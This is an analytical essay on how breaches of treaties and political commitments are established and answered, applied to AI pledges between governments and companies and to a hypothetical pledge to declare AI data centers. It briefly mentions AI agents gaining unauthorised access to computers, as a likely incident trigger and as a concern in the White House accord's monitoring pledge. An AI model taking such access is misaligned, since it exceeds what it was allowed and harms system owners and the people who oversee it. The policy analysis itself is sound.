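Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows one party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or end the treaty itself if the other commits a material breach. A breach is material if it amounts to repudiating the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. The rules are stricter for treaties among many states, because the innocent parties still owe obligations to one another.

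These steps take time. The United States found in 2014 that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it did not declare a material breach until 2018. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty six months later.

| Response | After a legal breach | After a political breach |
|---|---|---|
| Complain and demand an explanation | Allowed | Allowed |
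| Claim reparation | Allowed | No legal basis |
| Stop keeping the same promise | Needs a legal ground, such as Article 60 | Needs no legal ground |
| Stop performing a different treaty | Possible as a countermeasure | Not allowed on this ground |
| Retorsion, such as ending voluntary aid | Allowed | Allowed |

The fourth row shows the real legal disadvantage of a political commitment. A government whose neighbour ignores the Vienna Document may stop sending its own data or expel an attaché, but it cannot lawfully suspend a trade treaty in reply, because the neighbour has not broken international law.

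### The New START countermeasures

In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was barring inspections under New START, just after Washington had given notice of one. It claimed that resuming them would give the Americans "unilateral advantages", the Arms Control Association reported, and relied on a clause allowing temporary exemptions. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023.

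The United States responded that year with four countermeasures, according to the U.S. State Department. It stopped sending its twice-yearly data, stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required, and withheld telemetry from its missile launches. It also stopped facilitating Russian inspections, revoking the visas of inspectors and aircrew and the clearance for their aircraft.

A government can normally revoke a foreign official's visa whenever it likes, as an act of retorsion. Here the treaty obliged the United States to admit the inspectors, so revoking their visas needed a legal justification. The department said its measures met the requirements of prior notice, proportionality and reversibility, and promised to undo them if Russia returned to compliance.

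The measures closely matched what Russia had stopped doing, which is the simplest way to show proportionality. The United States did not suspend the limits on warheads and launchers as a countermeasure. Exceeding them would have been hard to present as a proportionate reply to missing data, especially since Russia said it was still observing them. The United States also continued to announce missile launches and major bomber exercises, because two separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required it.

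The legal route can become awkward when a treaty has many parties, as it did with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007. From 2011 the United States withheld data and inspections from Russia as countermeasures, but kept meeting its obligations to the other parties. It suspended the treaty towards all parties only in December 2023, after Russia had withdrawn. It cited a fundamental change of circumstances as its legal ground, because it could not take countermeasures against allies that had not breached the treaty.

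The governments that suspended the Vienna Document towards Russia did not have to meet any of these legal tests. They could stop complying without warning, go further than Russia had, and make no promise to resume. But a government that stops complying while the other side is keeping its word still commits a political breach, unless it reserved the right to stop.

### How a political promise can acquire legal effects

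Under the doctrine of estoppel, a state may lose the right to deny that its promise was binding if another state reasonably relied on the promise and suffered as a result. In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, then its colony, and promised to return them when Britain no longer needed them for defence. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held that Britain could not deny that this and related undertakings were binding, because it had repeated them for decades while Mauritius relied on them.

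Few arms control promises would pass this test. Reagan's promise of restraint, for instance, depended on his own judgment of Soviet conduct, so Moscow had little reason to rely on it lasting. The argument is even harder to make when a text expressly disclaims legal effect.

More commonly, a government writes a political promise into its own statutes, as members of the Missile Technology Control Regime do with export licences. Such a law does not give other governments a legal claim under international law.

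Going through the Security Council is the most powerful option, because its decisions bind all members of the United Nations. The Council can attach legal consequences to a promise that is only political, as it did with the Iran nuclear deal.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Nobody signed the text, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The State Department told Congress that November that the plan consisted of political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

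Six days after the deal, the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The resolution provided for lifting the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran and for restoring them through a procedure known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned automatically. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would bring them back.

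Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the nuclear limits, so he could hardly have claimed a material breach under Article 60, though he didn't need to. He objected mainly to the terms of the deal, including the expiry of its limits. Iran and some lawyers argued that the exit violated Resolution 2231. Washington replied that the Council had only called on states to support the deal and had not ordered them to perform it. On either view, the United States broke its political commitment to lift sanctions while Iran was keeping its side of the deal.

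The American sanctions were subject to legal conditions, though the exit itself was not. Iran sued under a 1955 friendship treaty, and in October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop obstructing trade in medicine, food and parts for civil aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. The European Union forbade its firms to obey the American sanctions, but many large ones left Iran anyway.

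Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps. It relied on the deal's text, which let it treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing. According to the U.S. State Department, by October 2024 Iran had 5,807 kilograms of enriched uranium in gas form, while the deal had allowed about 200. Some of it was enriched to 60 percent, and the limit was 3.67 percent. The department noted that producing enriched uranium does not by itself violate the NPT. It charged Iran with violating its duty to accept inspections but made no finding of non-adherence to the deal. Making no such finding was sensible after the American exit, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge against North Korea under the defunct Agreed Framework.

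In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback itself, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return in practice. Britain, France and Germany had a better claim when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. The Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned a month after the notice.

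Iran, Russia and China called the move void, arguing that the Europeans had not kept their own commitments or properly followed the deal's dispute procedure. So the resolution gave legal consequences to a political breach but did not settle who had committed it.

### Do "material" and "technical" still mean anything?

Article 60 requires a material breach so that a state cannot escape a treaty because the other side filed a form late. Political commitments have no such requirement, so a state can leave one over a late form or even without any breach, as Trump did when he withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

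Governments still distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones when they decide how to react. In 2016 inspectors twice found Iran less than a tonne over the deal's 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium. Iran sent the surplus abroad, and nobody invoked snapback. If the deal had been a treaty, governments would probably have called these technical breaches and reacted the same way.

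American officials have also judged how serious a breach is by tests that do not depend on Article 60. In 2005 the U.S. State Department said that a failure to meet inspection duties might come from "simple error", but an effort to build a bomb could not. In 2019 the department repeated that deliberate concealment can distinguish noncompliance from a technical mistake, even when two countries have otherwise done much the same thing. It also took a country's past record into account.

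These tests work equally well for political commitments. The Kyrgyz Republic's missing reports and Belarus's evasions in 2022 were both non-adherence, but Belarus gave a false explanation while a hostile army gathered on its territory. The tests can lead to a different result from Article 60, which is based on the importance of the provision and not on the motive. For example, the Soviet Union built the SS-25 deliberately, yet one extra type of missile did not obviously defeat the purpose of SALT II.

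States can write a threshold for noncompliance into a political text. The Iran deal used the term "significant non-performance" but did not define it, so each government had to judge for itself when Iran had crossed the line. That judgment was not difficult by late 2024, when Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was nearly thirty times the limit.

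## Which AI pledges are political, and have they been kept?

Companies have made many promises to governments about AI, but only the few promises between governments are political commitments of the kind at issue in SALT II and the Vienna Document. The table lists three pledges between governments, then three by companies. None of the six limits computing capacity or requires anyone to declare it.

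| Pledge | Made by | Main promise | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Cooperate on identifying the risks of advanced AI | None |
| Statements on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | United States and China | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Hold another round of talks and set up a channel for AI incidents | None |
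| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models that are too dangerous | The companies' own public reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, with President Trump | Set up four layers of controls and audits | An outside auditor for each company |

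### Promises between governments

The Bletchley Declaration came out of an AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed it. The signatories "resolve" to work together on safe AI, identify shared risks and develop their own policies on them. It is hard to see how a government could break most of these commitments. The signatories also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did in Seoul that May.

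A year later, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese government made the same point in its own account. "Affirmed the need" is weaker than saying they "will" maintain control, and neither government explained what human control requires. If an officer launches missiles because software reports an attack, a human has arguably made the decision. There is no public evidence that either country has broken the commitment, but outsiders could hardly find any, because it would lie in both countries' closely guarded launch procedures.

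Trump and Xi may have widened this promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not report him mentioning the armed forces.

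The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The public evidence that China made this promise is an American minister's remark on television, so Washington would struggle to show that China had broken it.

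### The dialogue of September 2026

The most concrete promise between the American and Chinese governments is to hold talks. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, so the talks avoided the main existing dispute about computing capacity. Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents.

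They announced this in separate texts, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text still used "AI".

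It is unclear whether the two governments kept the promise to meet. On 21 November Taiwan's United Daily News reported that they had confirmed a round of talks for the 27th. It also said the original agreement required a meeting in the fourth quarter, which would allow one in December. In early December the South China Morning Post found the status of the dialogue and the incident channel unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. There also seems to be no public report of the meeting planned for 27 November, though it may have taken place in private, which would still have kept the promise.

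The incident channel could become a confidence-building measure, as Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested about the dialogue, but the two governments have not publicly said what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to be reserved for more serious events, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

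The Helsinki threshold, by contrast, was a number of troops, and the governments that had to give notice commanded those troops. Most advanced AI systems belong to companies, so Triolo thought that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might fail to notify the other because it did not know about the incident.

### Why company pledges are different

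A pledge by OpenAI or Google to the White House is not a commitment between states. International law does not govern it, and if the company breaks it, no state has breached a commitment to another.

Company pledges can also be enforced in ways that promises between governments cannot. A government can turn a company's pledge into a statute, which it cannot do to another government's promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, even if the promise was voluntary. But company pledges are rarely reciprocal, so if OpenAI stops testing its models, Google is not released from its promise to test.

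Company pledges are still useful evidence on some questions that also arise with states' pledges, such as whether outsiders can judge a vaguely worded promise and what happens when nobody is assigned to check it. They are poor evidence of how a government would behave if it feared a rival was secretly gaining a military advantage.

### An audit of the White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies made them that September, and Apple did in 2024. The companies committed to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-made content, report publicly, research social risks, and use AI for public benefit.

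The first round of commitments, in July, applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company slightly behind the leader had no obligations for its new models. The second round, in September, applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

The government created no way to monitor these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

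The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only months before, came last with 13.

| Part of the pledge | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92 percent on average | Half the companies made no such models and so could pass without doing anything |
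| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies | Companies have a commercial reason to do this anyway |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34 percent on average | Probably a real gap, since a reward works only if people know about it |
| Protecting model weights | 17 percent on average | Companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret |
| Sharing private information with the government | 2 of 16 companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal agreements that gave government testers access |

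(The paper also gives 22.9 percent for protecting weights, but that is too high to fit its scores for individual companies.)

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, but only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero without having broken its pledge. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

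The audit therefore shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of the companies' promises 15 to 17 months after most of them had signed, not that the companies broke 47 percent of them. Vague wording was part of the reason. For example, the companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy", and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count. They also could not tell what the companies would have done without the pledge, a problem that also makes compliance with treaties hard to interpret.

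### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI as well as the main American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

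The deadline gave outsiders something definite to check. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. On that count, eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline. As with the annual data under the Vienna Document, nobody needed access to secrets to show that a company had not published its framework.

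*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A low score does not prove a breach, because the companies had not promised to meet those criteria and the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds.

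The best-known accusation of a breach concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, until 22 days later, on 16 April. Critics found the first version lacking in detail, especially on external testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and Time reported it.

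Google had said in April it had not published a card because the release was "experimental". In August it told Time that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google's reply about safety checks addressed whether it had tested the model, but the complaint was mainly about what it had told the public and when.

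The parliamentarians had a good case on the purpose of the promise but a weaker one on its wording. The Seoul text required companies to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did so, but it set no deadline for publishing each test's results. The White House commitments, which Google had also signed, were a better basis for the complaint. In them, companies promised a public report on each significant new model release within the commitments' scope, and Google was presenting Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading model of its day. But the companies did not promise to publish the report on the day of release.

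The "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro resembles Belarus's claim in 2022 that its exercise with Russia was a surprise drill. In both cases the label mattered less than what was happening, and members of the public were already using Gemini. The Seoul commitments created no body to hear complaints, so no one could rule on the one that the parliamentarians published and Google denied.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

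A company can also drop a promise openly. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

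Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while its rivals raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that no single developer could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. It replaced the old pledge with promises to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

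Critics replied that a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing requires sacrifice, and that Anthropic gave up its promise at just such a time. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic revised its policy but did not breach it. It had always reserved the right to amend the document, and it announced the change before relying on it, much as Reagan did before he exceeded the SALT II limits in 1986. People who read the pledge as unconditional had overlooked an exception in an earlier version, which already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

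The Seoul commitments are harder to reconcile with the new policy. Anthropic had promised governments not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, with no exception for competition. It could reply that companies set their own thresholds and may take rivals' conduct into account. But if a company can raise a threshold whenever it is about to cross it, the promise restrains it very little. No government appears to have made a formal finding on whether the policy is consistent with the commitments.

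The Free Press Journal reported that by early December 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had both written that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. If Anthropic's own account is accurate, the company slowed down after giving up its promise to pause, which complicates the critics' case.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each also promised that an internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases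 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it added no regulatory requirements. Although the president signed it, the accord is not a commitment between states, because no other government is involved.

The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no equivalent. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies did not promise to publish the results, so an audit like that of Wang and colleagues would have little to assess. It is also too early to judge compliance, since the companies signed only in late September and set no deadlines.

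### Where law has taken over

The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some governments have already written parts of the earlier pledges into law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

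The California law addresses both disputes. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the day they deploy it, so a 22-day delay would now break the law. A developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework, but it may still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Unlike the six pledges, these laws also use computing power to determine which developers take on extra duties. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's threshold is 10^26. Neither law limits how much computing power a developer may use.

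## How would a breach of an AI compute pledge be established and answered?

No government has promised another that it will declare or limit its AI computing capacity. Researchers have been drafting such promises since at least 2023, and some drafts describe what should happen when a state breaks one.

### What the proposals would declare or limit

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring.

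Each state would also have 120 days to move every sizeable group of AI chips into declared facilities. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and numbers, and update it every 90 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. The proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre set numerical thresholds. The other four concentrate on how to check an agreement. The Miotti and Aguirre proposals also limit computing speed, and the table converts those limits into a number of H100 chips, at about 10^15 calculations per second each.

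| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

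The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues say their own numbers are guesses.

They wrote their draft as a treaty, with parties, entry into force and a withdrawal clause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two more proposals, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a conditional AI safety treaty. It also points out that the international proposals depend on technology that is not ready, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. A pledge made in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on declarations,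 satellites and visits.

Most of the detail on breach is in Scher and colleagues' draft. Under that draft, a state that suspects another of a breach notifies it, and the other must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, an executive council can find a violation, demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions.

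The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centers or a finding against itself. Yet any state with "credible evidence" of a serious breach could take "protective actions", including military strikes on computing facilities. The draft calls these a last resort, and the council would review them only afterwards.

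Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but leave open what should trigger a response, who should run the system and how states should settle disputes.

### Which form would come first?

Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical path to their agreement. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about chips. Later the two governments would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers each year and announce major training runs in advance. These early steps would be political commitments, and the treaty would follow.

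Speed is a good reason to expect that order. START I took more than three years to get from signature to entry into force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training limit would, after three years, permit models as capable as those that needed 27 times as much computation when the leaders signed. Leaders could announce a political commitment at any summit. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

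An American president could also make a politically binding pledge without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The 1961 statute on arms limits would probably not block a promise to declare data centers, because declaring them limits nothing. A cap on computing would be easier to dispute, since lawyers could argue over whether civilian chips count as armaments.

Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so governments may want to try out a definition for a few years in a text that they can easily rewrite.

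Relations between Washington and Beijing may not allow more. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, VOA reported. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

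The first argument for a treaty is that companies own most data centers, so a government can declare them reliably only if it can make the owners report. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 calculations per second, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute would be harder to undo, and Congress has passed statutes to carry out treaties, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress could also pass one to support a political commitment, but it would have less reason to.

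A treaty is also more attractive when states give up a lot by keeping the promise. A state that switched off its chips while a rival secretly kept training might never catch up, so it would want every legal remedy available. But a treaty would not stop a government that had decided to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that even shared export controls are difficult to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement.

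A politically binding commitment is therefore a reasonable choice for a promise to declare data centers. A treaty matters more for a promise to shut them down or cap them, and such a promise will be much harder to get.

### An invented example

The states, dates and figures in this example are invented. On 1 March, states A and B issue a joint statement that each "will declare every AI data center above 100 megawatts". They will exchange lists on 1 July and update them every six months. A megawatt supports roughly 1,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 100,000 H100s, the level at which Aguirre would ban a facility.

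A's list adds up to 2,000 megawatts. B's analysts estimate 2,300, with a standard error of 250, which is the typical size of their errors. The gap is 300 megawatts, or 1.2 standard errors. If A's list is complete and B's errors follow a bell curve, B will overestimate by at least this much about one time in nine.

An estimate of 2,300 megawatts is most likely if A has 300 undeclared megawatts, but even then it is only about twice as likely as it would be if A had none. Suppose B had put the chance of an incomplete list at 10 percent before making its estimate. The estimate should raise that to 19 percent at most, not to eight in nine. B therefore has grounds to question A about its list, but not to conclude that A has broken the pledge.

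Even if A's list were complete every year, five independent annual estimates would give B a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one gap this large. The gap could also come from sites that A never promised to declare. Three such data centers of 95 megawatts each would add 285 megawatts to B's estimate without appearing on A's list.

Estimating the total is also a poor way to detect cheating. One hidden site of 150 megawatts would shift B's estimate by only 0.6 standard errors on average. A would typically have to hide 500 megawatts, equal to a quarter of its declared total, for the gap to reach two standard errors.

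In October, B's analysts find a 150-megawatt data center that is not on the list, and photographs of its power lines and cooling equipment confirm its size. Such a discovery is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them, though they base this on a single public analysis. They think hiding a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult but can't be ruled out.

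B no longer has to rely on its estimate of the total. If the site was an AI data center on 1 July, A's list was incomplete, even if A's true total was lower than B thought. The discovery may also explain half the gap. If B's estimate of 2,300 megawatts already included the site, 150 megawatts remain unexplained, and measurement error alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. If the estimate left the site out, it rises to 2,450 megawatts and the unexplained gap is still 300.

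B still does not know what the site is for, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady supply of power. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. B also does not know whether A left the site out by mistake, since the owner may not have told A's government about it.

### Choosing a grade and publishing the evidence

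B should first check what A promised and from what date. If the owner converted a cryptocurrency mine to AI in August, A's July list was correct and A need not list the site until January. B can easily work this out from the joint statement. If the two leaders had only made speeches, as they did over SALT II, B might first have to show that A had accepted the 100-megawatt threshold.

The grades that the US State Department now uses for political commitments fit the example well.

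| What B has established | What remains open | Fitting grade |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate is 300 megawatts above A's total | Measurement error, or sites below the threshold | None; B asks privately |
| A 150-megawatt data center is missing from the list | Whether it was used for AI on 1 July | Adherence concern |
| The site was used for AI on 1 July | Whether A omitted it by mistake | Non-adherence |
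| A's officials knew about the site and left it out | Their reasons | Non-adherence, described as deliberate |

An honest mistake is still non-adherence, because A promised to declare every site, not merely to try. A's intent should affect how B responds more than whether B finds non-adherence.

B can publish much of its evidence, unlike the United States in the telemetry dispute. Anyone can buy satellite photographs, and building permits and company documents are often public. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used such sources to locate facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. B could publish the coordinates of the missing site and let other governments and journalists check.

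Evidence that the site runs AI may be harder to publish, since it might come from an informant or an intercepted message. B would then have to choose between raising a concern that anyone can check and announcing a finding that others must take on trust. Raising the concern will often be more useful, because other governments can repeat it without relying on B's intelligence services.

Asking about a site also reveals what B can see. If A has hidden three sites and B asks about one, A learns that B has probably missed the other two. B could instead start by asking A to recheck its whole list, without naming the site. A could then correct an honest mistake, but if it was hiding sites, it would not know how many to admit.

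### Where to ask and how long to wait

B should ask in private first, through whatever body the pledge sets up. If there is none, B will have to use its embassy or improvise. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would be a poor substitute, because it is meant for accidents.

The Vienna Document gives a state 48 hours to explain unusual troop movements. A longer period is reasonable here, because a data center cannot move overnight and A may need time to question the owner, but it should not be much longer. By Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 150,000 H100s would pass 10^24 calculations in under two hours and reach 10^27 in about 78 days. Miotti and Aguirre would ban training runs that reach 10^27. The invented pledge does not ban any training, but B wants the list because capacity on this scale matters. If A had three months to correct its list, the site could finish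 a run of 10^27 calculations before anyone visited it.

A could reasonably have two days to acknowledge the question, ten to explain and thirty to correct the list and admit visitors. If it does all this, B should publicly declare the matter closed. Otherwise the breach stays on record indefinitely, as the breach over the Soviet notice of Zapad-81 did.

### Answering in proportion or stopping

Suppose A refuses to explain. B needs no legal ground to respond in kind, so it could leave 150 megawatts off its own next list, the same amount A omitted. But both states would then know less, and B would lose its best argument, that it had kept its word.

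B could also stop exchanging lists altogether. The missing site is 7 percent of A's corrected total, so B would lose accurate information about the other 93 percent. That makes sense only if B no longer trusts the rest of the list, for example because A has hidden a second site after correcting the first omission.

Retorsion outside the pledge will usually work better. B could refuse export licences for chips going to the site's owner, or suspend a joint research programme, while continuing to send its own lists. It should also state publicly what would end the measure, as Scher and colleagues require for their protective actions.

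### How vague terms could repeat the old disputes

The example assumes that A and B agree on what 150 megawatts means. A data center might have a grid connection of 120 megawatts, servers that can use 85 and an average consumption of 70. If A counts the servers and B counts the connection, A will leave the site off its list and B will accuse A of a breach, both in good faith. The SS-25 dispute arose in much the same way, from a 5 percent limit with no agreed starting weight.

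The word "AI" is no clearer, since a site might rent half of its chips to AI developers and use the rest for weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues avoid asking about purpose by covering any group of chips above the size limit that could train or run AI. This definition is easier to apply but much broader, because it includes every supercomputer. A state could also divide a 150-megawatt site into two 75-megawatt sites with different owners, much as Russia appears to have divided its exercises.

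The term "large training run" would cause similar trouble. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text first and then refine it in later stages. Suppose two states promise to announce any run above 10^26 calculations, and a company uses 7 × 10^25 for the first stage and 5 × 10^25 for the second. The total would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for later stages, but they do not specify in their definitions whether several later runs on the same model count together.

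They also ban "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", wording taken from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A similar rule in SALT II led to the telemetry dispute, and this one could lead to a dispute over data centers, which routinely encrypt their traffic to protect customers. One state could say that the encryption hides a training run and the other that it protects trade secrets, and both could be right. The drafters could avoid the argument by listing the forbidden acts, such as disguising cooling equipment or moving chips between sites before a visit.

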